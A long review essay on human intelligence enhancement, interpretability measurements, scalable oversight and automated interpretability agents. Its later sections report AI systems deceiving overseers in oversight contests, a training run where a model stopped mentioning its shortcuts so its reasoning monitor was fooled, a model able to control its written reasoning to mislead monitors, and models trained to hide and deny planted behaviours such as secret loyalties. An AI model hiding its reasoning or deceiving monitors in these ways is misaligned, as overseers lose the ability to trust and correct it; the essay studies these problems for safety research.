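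Whether enhanced people could do the work depends on how the AI failed. If developers never built an AI researcher they could trust, it makes sense to turn to enhanced people, because they may deserve more trust. If developers built one but ran out of time, enhanced people would be even slower, so they would help only if somebody first made more time.

In the hard case, no amount of work by top experts is enough, even if trustworthy AIs of that level help to build somewhat more capable ones. Enhanced people would then have to supply something that a million tireless experts could not. Yudkowsky and Soares's candidate is the ability to know when an idea is right. Adding more experts who lack that ability wouldn't produce it. But Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to explain why a trustworthy AI couldn't acquire it. Carlsmith also thinks it "far from clear" that any amount of enhanced labour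 would be enough in this case.

### Why more intelligence might lower the risk

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and blogs as tsvibt, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that making many people more intelligent would lower the risk that AI destroys humanity (an existential risk, or X-risk).

His shortest argument uses the reversal test, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He says that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest. He concludes that making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk, though he admits that this isn't really a proof.

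The opening premise is easy to doubt, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to invent dangerous AI, or never invent it. Benson-Tilsen dismisses this possibility with just "No". The test also works best for small changes. Even if a few extra IQ points would make the world safer, fifty might not.

Benson-Tilsen's claim that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones is stronger. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, making a pile of nuclear material melt down is much easier than getting usable energy from it. He thinks the same is true of AI, and that trial and error widens the gap. People trying to build a powerful AI can fail a hundred times and learn from each failure, but those trying to make one safe may get a single attempt, so they have to work out more of the answer by thinking.

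Enhancing researchers could also make a dangerous AI more likely, as a simple model shows. Suppose a dangerous AI needs two more ideas and a safe one needs ten, and researchers have a 50% chance of finding each idea in time. If enhancement raises that chance to 70%, the chance of finding all ten ideas for a safe AI rises 29-fold, from 0.1% to 2.8%. The chance of finding both ideas for a dangerous AI only about doubles, from 25% to 49%, but that is a much larger increase in absolute terms.

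The argument therefore works best if a dangerous AI is coming anyway. If researchers already had a 98% chance of finding each of the two ideas needed to build one, the chance of a dangerous AI would be about 96%, and extra intelligence could raise it only slightly.

Benson-Tilsen also gives social reasons. If millions of very able people were already curing diseases, society would have less reason to gamble on AI to do it. Cleverer leaders of AI companies would find the danger harder to ignore, and ordinary AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves. The last two points hold only if very intelligent people tend to conclude that AI is as dangerous as he thinks.

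### Why it might raise the risk

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen then listed every reason he could think of against his own project. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause". He assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because limiting it to people of good character would be largely impractical and ethically fraught.

Enhancement would probably speed up speculative research into new kinds of AI much more than big training runs, because the research depends on difficult ideas, while training runs depend heavily on money and chips. Governments would also find speculative research harder to control, because people can do it on ordinary computers, whereas a large data centre is easy to detect. AI companies could use money and status to recruit enhanced people. Growing up with warnings about AI might not stop those people from joining, since many of today's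 recruits have heard the warnings too.

Safety research might gain less from enhanced people than capabilities research would. Experiments on making AI more capable give quick feedback, and many people can pursue different ideas at once. In alignment, researchers have to master a list of known obstacles before they know where to look for solutions. They also need patience, humility and the ability to notice their own mistakes, and these may not rise much with IQ.

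Benson-Tilsen alludes here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole task gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share gets. Suppose enhanced people do technical work ten times faster and everything else at the usual speed. If technical work makes up 90% of capabilities research and 50% of alignment research, capabilities research goes about 5.3 times faster and alignment research only about 1.8 times faster.

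Even an equal speed-up might not help. Suppose a dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is thirty. If both arrive twice as fast, the AI takes five years and the solution fifteen, so the AI still arrives first. With the unequal speed-ups, the AI takes less than two years and the solution more than sixteen.

Regulation could also fall behind. Lawmakers and the public need time to learn about the danger, understand it and negotiate, and most of them are already alive and would gain little from enhancement. Past some threshold, AI researchers could stay ahead of the rules, as tax evaders and media pirates sometimes do. Benson-Tilsen also worries that bitter arguments over enhancement could use up the political attention needed for AI.

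Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this by putting the halt first. They also imagine visibly altruistic researchers in a carefully designed institution, not a technology open to everyone. If enhancement did become widely available, the halt would have to restrain an increasingly intelligent population, and it would be most likely to fail to stop speculative research on ordinary computers.

### Whether enhanced people would be safe

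Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and people have some ability to tell who is kind.

The commenter jdp attacked this idea in a reply to *AI as a science*. Soares wanted people to understand an AI's workings in detail before trusting it with great power. jdp argued that the same standard would rule out enhanced people, because nobody can take a brain apart and verify its motives either. jdp wrote that anyone terrified of superhuman machines should also be frightened of people with IQs above 300 who still had ordinary instincts and the usual desire for status.

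jdp's own conclusion was that people can sometimes trust systems they can't fully analyse, including AI. Neural networks are sturdier than Soares supposes, on this view, and later parts of a network can correct the errors when researchers disable an earlier part. Someone who rejected that optimism could accept the comparison and distrust enhanced people as well.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith gives a reason to take the comparison seriously. He thinks people feel safe around each other largely because society limits what any individual can get away with. There is no long record of humans turning down a good chance to seize power. Soares's own essay contains an example, though he meant it as a warning about AI. If a town made Bob, an ordinary man, its mock dictator, his behavior would be a poor guide to what he would do with a real army.

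The best reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares want modest gains, made slowly, so that enhanced people never become very different from people everyone already knows how to live with. Nobody in this debate is proposing an IQ of 300. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but expect good institutions to make it manageable. Enhanced people would also lack some of the abilities that make a hostile AI so frightening. They couldn't copy themselves, and they would think at roughly human speed. These limits would make them slower researchers than an AI, but also easier to stop.

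It is less clear how modest the gain would be. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, and no higher, because going further would be an unnecessary risk. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably no one ever has. A 50-point gain would be enough only for someone who would otherwise have had an IQ of 155, which is already about one person in 8,000. No test can measure IQ reliably at this level, so these figures only show roughly how unusual such a person would be.

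Experience with ordinary people is fairly good evidence about someone slightly cleverer than von Neumann, but much weaker evidence about a kind of person who has never existed. The gain in intelligence has to be small enough that enhanced people remain familiar and large enough that they succeed where the best experts fail. Nobody knows whether any gain meets both conditions. Increasing intelligence gradually would at least give people a chance to stop if something looked wrong.

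Benson-Tilsen also worries that the first enhanced people might form a close community, check each other's mistakes less and receive too much deference from everyone else. They could then share a blind spot, much as several copies of one AI assistant would.

### Whether they would have better judgement

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal requires enhanced people to be better judges of their own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly enough to include wisdom and good judgement, but he concedes that in practice raising intelligence would mean raising IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to raise. He also lists an argument that compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

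Isaac Newton was one of the ablest people who ever lived, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Einstein spent roughly the last thirty years of his life on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people more capable than Newton or Einstein. They may be right, but Newton's career gives little reason to think he was nearly clever enough to avoid the alchemists' mistake.

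More systematic evidence about achievement comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted Americans since the 1970s. It found that even within the top 1% of ability, children with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents. Extra ability therefore seems to matter at very high levels too. But doctorates and patents are poor measures of whether people know when they are wrong.

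A reader commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and pointed out that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about AI risk. After someone objected that the estimate assumed a worldwide average IQ of 100, the reader gave revised figures that included one million and 7.5 million.

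This is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts against those people's judgement only if the risk is as serious as the reader believes, and some of them may have good reasons to disagree. Even if they are wrong, their judgement should be compared with everyone else's. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people work on AI risk and 200 of them have IQs above 145. Those 200 would be one in 37,500 of the 7.5 million people with IQs that high, while the other 1,800 would be about one in 4.5 million of the rest of the world. Almost nobody in either group would work on the problem, but the very able would be about 120 times as likely to. This wouldn't prove that they have better judgement, because many of the jobs require technical skill.

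Disagreement among very able people is more revealing. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. They couldn't work out who was right, even though Yudkowsky thinks both men are honest. This supports his claim that today's researchers can't reliably recognise a real solution. It also suggests that being very clever by present standards doesn't help much.

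Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks too, so people with more brainpower should get better at them. Researchers could test this without enhancing anyone by asking people across a wide range of ability to predict which experiments will replicate, or which proposed proofs contain an error, and to state how confident they are. If overconfidence keeps shrinking up to the ablest people, that would be some reason to expect even less of it in people enhanced beyond that level. If it levels off, raising IQ alone would probably give people more ideas without making them much better at recognising the bad ones.

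## Measurements of how readable AI models stay as they grow more capable

How much help people will need to understand a far more capable AI depends on how much its concepts differ from ours. Ordinary people with modest assistants might manage if the concepts are similar, but even enhanced people could struggle if they aren't. Olah sketched a curve of how readable models are as they grow more capable, and guessed that their concepts would become alien somewhere past human level. Nobody has since measured the whole curve, though several studies offer evidence about parts of it.

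### Human concepts inside a chess network

Chess players have named many of the ideas they use, so researchers can check whether a machine's internal activity reflects them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six of these ideas in a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. One was the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't chase a knight away.

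The network processes a position in 18 layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. To look for a concept in a layer, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples. Their simplest probe looks at 1,024 numbers from the layer, written r, and searches for a set of weights v such that

v · r(position with an outpost) > v · r(position without one)

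for as many pairs of positions as possible. If the probe also works on positions it hasn't seen, the layer contains information about outposts. A probe that guesses gets about half of the pairs right.

In layers 2 and 5, this probe was right about 80 to 85% of the time for the clearest concepts. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%, which is close to guessing. The researchers also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. When they trained the simplest probe on ordinary chess and tested it on these positions, its accuracy on outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They describe the overall drop as 10 to 20%, but their detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. They conclude that the network relies more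 on memorised patterns than on general principles, which fits with its play being much closer to amateur level in Chess960.

A high score shows that the network contains the information in a form the probe can find, but not that the network uses it to choose its move. Barez and colleagues caution researchers about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

A low score is even harder to interpret, because the probe may have missed information that is there. Another of the study's probes reads a layer's activity for the whole position, while the simplest one reads it at a single point. The whole-position probe did worse, scoring 57% for control of the centre in ordinary chess against the simplest probe's 77%. The higher score shows the information was there, and the more complicated probe missed it, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from.

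The network may also no longer need to represent the outpost that made a move attractive, because its evaluation of the move is nearly final by layer 15.

Lomasov and colleagues studied one chess model with one level of playing strength, so their study is weak evidence for their claim that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. Its layers, such as 2 and 15, are stages of the same calculation, so comparing them doesn't show what happens as playing strength rises. The study is good evidence that late layers are hard to read with these probes. Testing the claim about capability would require a series of networks of the same design, from weak to strong, and a check on whether human concepts get harder to find in the stronger ones. People may also come to understand concepts that are alien to them today, since grandmasters have learned some of the concepts of AlphaZero,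 a superhuman chess program.

### Whether strong models end up alike

Huh and colleagues proposed in their 2024 "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" that as models improve, they converge on a shared way of representing the world, even if one model learned from images and another from text. If each capable network instead developed its own concepts, people would have to learn to understand each new one from scratch.

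Two models may use different quantities of numbers to represent the same thing, so researchers compare which things each model represents as similar, rather than the numbers themselves. Suppose they have 1,024 images, each with a caption. For each image, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to that image's caption, and count how many belong to the same ten images. This is a local measure, because it uses only close neighbours. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

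Both kinds of score rise as models get bigger and better, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of this rise has nothing to do with shared concepts. If two unrelated representations each use d numbers to describe each of n items, their CKA score grows roughly in line with d/n. Bigger models use more numbers, so they look more alike by chance. The local measure is hardly affected, because its chance level when counting k neighbours is k/(n − 1), which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, whatever the size of the model.

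Bigger models can also score as more similar simply because they have more layers to compare. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score is likely to be higher for the larger models even if no pair is truly similar.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they knew the score τ that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then calculated

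calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ)

and counted anything below τ as zero.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the local measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This suggests that stronger models increasingly agree about which things are most alike, but not about how alike they are. For example, two models might both place the viola and the cello closest to the violin but disagree about the distances.

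Researchers still disagree about how to read these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) showed that correcting for the choice of the best layer can itself make the global trend disappear, so it treats global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but accepts that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. The growing overlap between close neighbours is the best supported finding, since it survives the correction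 that weakened the others.

But models that agree with each other may not agree with people, since two models trained on similar data could easily share a concept that no person has. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors thought to make models converge also bring them closer to human brains.

Convergence would still help people understand models in steps, because what they learned about one model's concepts would partly carry over to its successor. It would also make joshc's idea more plausible that an AI might find another AI's internals easier to interpret than a person would. But if capable models from rival companies all end up with similar concepts, they are more likely to share blind spots.

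Networks with similar representations can also use different methods. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers around a circle, so comparing which numbers are neighbours in each might make the networks look almost identical, even though only the pizza network does worse on numbers opposite each other on the circle.

### How far a weaker judge can reach

People might be able to supervise an AI whose concepts they don't share, as long as a weaker judge can tell when it is misbehaving. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker the judge can be. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a deceiver, and scored both with the Elo system that chess players use. An overseer with score G beats a deceiver with score D with probability

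1 / (1 + 10^((D − G)/400))

If the two scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the deceiver is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one contest in 11.

Each AI model has a general score, which comes from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It also has separate scores for overseeing and deceiving in each task, since a model might be much better at one than the other. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's score on a task stays flat until the model can do the task at all, then rises in a straight line with its general score, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps. For example, extra intelligence doesn't help someone who already plays perfect noughts and crosses.

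They ran four tasks: spotting a deceiver in a group, judging a debate, finding hidden flaws in computer code, and containing an AI in a role-played scenario. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger. The estimate was 51.7% for the debate, which is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the others. All four estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

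In three of the four tasks, overseers gained more from general ability than deceivers did. The exception was the code task, where stronger deceivers won more often, mainly because their flawed programs were more likely to work as intended. When a flaw did work, the deceiver's greater general ability didn't make it any harder to spot.

Their model can also be used to work out when several small steps are better than one large one. In each step, a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 1,200 points and assumes that overseers and deceivers gain equally from general ability. The columns differ in how often an overseer beats a deceiver of the same general ability.

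| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equal 50% of the time | 91% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 13% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 19% | 83% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 7% | 76% |

Dividing the gap into small steps helps a great deal if catching a deception is much easier than getting away with one. If the two are equally hard, it makes matters worse, because every extra step is another chance to fail. Too many steps hurt even when the overseer has a large advantage, and the best case in the table still fails about one time in six.

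These figures are optimistic because Engels and colleagues ran only single steps, and multiplying the results assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, as they would if the overseers shared a blind spot. The deceivers in these tasks were also instructed to deceive, so they may poorly represent an AI that has its own reasons to do so.

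An overseer can also succeed without understanding much. For example, a judge can pick the honest side of a debate without learning how either debater works, so these scores measure something closer to verification than to understanding.

### Reasoning that people can read, for now

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This "chain of thought" is the easiest part of a model to read, because it doesn't require a probe or knowledge of the weights. OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on coding tasks. This could work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

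*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on both, but an AI did the scoring, and the researchers warn that their method doesn't test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

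Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether much weaker models could finish a problem when given part of the written reasoning of a model that had solved it. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. Its reasoning was concise, and a weaker reader may need steps that concise reasoning leaves out.

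This should worry anyone who wants weaker assistants to explain stronger systems, but the trend has exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a capable model can still show its work. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning, which means outsiders already can't read all of it.

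Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative to its developers. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, open mention of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

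The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

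The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the channel had become only partly reliable. That may be more dangerous than losing the channel completely, because people would probably keep trusting it.

Developers might not notice in time if models become less readable. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model mislead a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. New model designs could also make reasoning harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asks how much of it would remain in models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.

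It may be possible to train models to be more readable. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests several ways to do this, but on models with at most 24 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Even if a method works on these models, a company might not use it on its best model if it makes that model slower or less capable.

### Past the human range

Nobody has measured how readable an AI is when it is well past human level across many fields. The chess network plays only chess, at about grandmaster level. Gröger and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families, which are several years old, and Engels and colleagues used models like GPT-4o. Today's best models are far more capable than any of these.

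Repeating these studies on stronger models would help, but most methods need a person who already knows the answer. A probe for knight outposts needs experts to label examples of outposts, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. Google could count silent shortcuts only because it could recognise the signs of a shortcut in the finished work. If a system solved problems in ways people couldn't follow, Google might not know which solutions were shortcuts.

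This would be harder still for the target system, which might rely on concepts that combine several sciences. An explanation of a chess move only has to draw on chess, but no single expert could judge whether an explanation of those concepts was right.

The comparison of neighbours doesn't have this problem, because it requires no labels or correct answers. Researchers could run it on two systems of any ability. But agreement between the systems would only show that they resembled each other, and people might not understand either of them.

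## Experiments in which AI systems explain other AI systems

People can't label every part of a large model by hand, even when they recognise its concepts. Automated interpretability gives the job to another AI. The first systems described one neuron at a time, and newer ones are agents that plan and run their own experiments. A chain of AI assistants would have to do this kind of work at every step.

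### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Barez and colleagues treat their method as the classical one:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record how strongly a neuron responds to each word.
2. An explainer AI reads the passages that activate the neuron most and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files".
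3. A simulator AI reads only the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of some new text.
4. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron responds to the words "dog", "cat", "table" and "puppy" with strengths of 8, 0, 0 and 6. If the description is "dogs", the simulator might predict 10, 0, 0 and 10, which scores 0.98. If the description is "animals", it would also predict 10 for "cat", and the score would drop to 0.57. But if the new text never mentions cats, both descriptions get the same score, so the scores depend heavily on which text the researchers choose. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices in setting up the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

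Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the largest GPT-2 had a description scoring at least 0.8, or about one in 300. One reason for the low scores is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits.

Researchers now usually describe features instead of neurons. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is more likely than a neuron to respond to just one thing. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights. As with the chess probes, finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that the autoencoder may also reproduce the activity through a different computation from the model's.

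### From labels to experiments

A description based on a few striking passages can easily miss what they have in common. Researchers at MIT therefore built agents that could test their own ideas. The researchers first tried the agents on functions they had written, so they knew the right answers. The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. The team's 2024 agent, MAIA, generates and edits pictures to find out what a neuron in an image network responds to.

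*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models with a system called InterpAgent. The agent starts with a description of a feature and writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, rates the description on seven measures, and uses the worst results to revise the description. It can also turn the feature up or down to see whether the model's output changes.

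In one case the first description of a feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised versions all added that the text was in informal French. In another case the agent couldn't choose between computer code and scientific writing, so it reported that the feature seemed to have more than one meaning.

The overall results are less impressive than they look. A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did and 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call this a consistent improvement, but each original competed against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini result is almost exactly 80%, and the Claude result comes from only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini,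 the original ranked first more often than the revisions from any single round.

The interventions provide better evidence. When a user asked for features related to explosives, InterpAgent found a candidate in a small Gemma model and suppressed it. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit one and answered ordinary questions normally. This suggests that the feature contributes to the model's refusals, though the demonstration covered only a few prompts. The agent also rediscovered neurons that other researchers had identified by hand in a specially simplified network.

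### An agent that seemed to match human experts

Researchers identify features to learn what a model represents. To learn how the model uses that information, they look for a circuit, a group of components that carry out a task together. For example, to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a model has to detect that John appears twice and copy the other name. Human researchers had worked out which of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between words, do each part of this task.

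In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could reproduce six analyses like this one. The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and 20 example prompts. It could see which words an attention head attended to, translate a layer's activity into a provisional guess at the next word, and replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence. It used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched.

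The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one go. When the researchers looked more closely, they found several problems with their own evaluation.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. One paper had described a head as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the paper might have been right but would still have lost marks.

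The evaluation also did not assess how the agent reached its answer, so an agent that made a lucky guess would get the same mark as one that designed careful experiments.

The most serious problem was that Claude could recall some of the answers without running any experiments, including which heads are in the Mary-and-John circuit and what they do. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised them too. The researchers could easily have missed the problem, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For some of the other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

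To test how much Claude relied on memory, researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply, so Claude was using the results to some extent. Its high accuracy with moderate scrambling could mean that it was remembering the answer or that it could still make out the real pattern.

They then tried a measure that doesn't need a human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect what the model predicts. The measure scores a grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores for putting exchangeable heads together and keeping others apart. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. On average the agent scored below the experts on all five circuits tested this way,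 though only slightly on two. The gap was widest on LLaMA-7B, the largest model, where the experts scored 0.17 and the agent averaged −0.13.

This measure covers only how the agent grouped the heads, not whether its descriptions were right. It is still better than the original comparison for judging how the agent would do on the target system, because nobody will have published answers for that system.

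### Tools that put internal activity into words

Agents might do better if they could read a model's internal activity directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about such activity. They found that the trained models matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests similar to the game Hubinger described.

Anthropic developed a tool that doesn't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to explain. One copy learns to describe a piece of the model's activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from those words alone. They measured success as

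1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activity / total variance of the real activity)

and reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the words captured most of the variation but left out a good deal. Nothing in this measure requires the text to be true or readable. The researchers kept it in ordinary English by first training the copies on written summaries and then penalising them for drifting too far.

The tool helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The tool also indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

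The descriptions can contain invented details, such as a king whom a passage about a dynasty never mentions. Claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the edit back into activity and added that activity to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

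An auditing agent with this tool was better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Other tests of such tools have been less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts just by chatting with the model. This rose to 58% when the agent could ask another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue.

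Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests, but the agent often didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the important parts of their output, or failed to turn the evidence into a theory.

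### Why the tools brought no gain on ordinary behaviour

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies odd behaviour that nobody planted. The paper's system samples a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, picks out something unexpected and edits the prompt to find the cause.

For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(10, 2). It gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

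The researchers then used these experiments to test the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated whether an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

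The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This failure mattered less in the earlier auditing games because, if a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an agent can look for a concept that is active inside the model but unrelated to the conversation. When Gemma misread the function, the cause was visible in the prompt, and the difficulty was recognising it as the cause.

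This is fairly strong evidence, partly because all four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles and had no obvious reason to want them to fail. But the evidence concerns questions that anyone could answer by editing the prompt and running the model again. The tools might be more useful where that isn't possible, for example if a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result a bad sign for harder cases. They also re-examined four of the natural language autoencoder's published successes, including the Russian answers, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

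Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that current mechanistic tools don't clearly help interpretability agents. They base this on the study by Karvonen and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence. They also argue that a model should find it difficult to hide deception from a capable enough agent with a range of tools, but they rate automated interpretability as having low robustness to deception.

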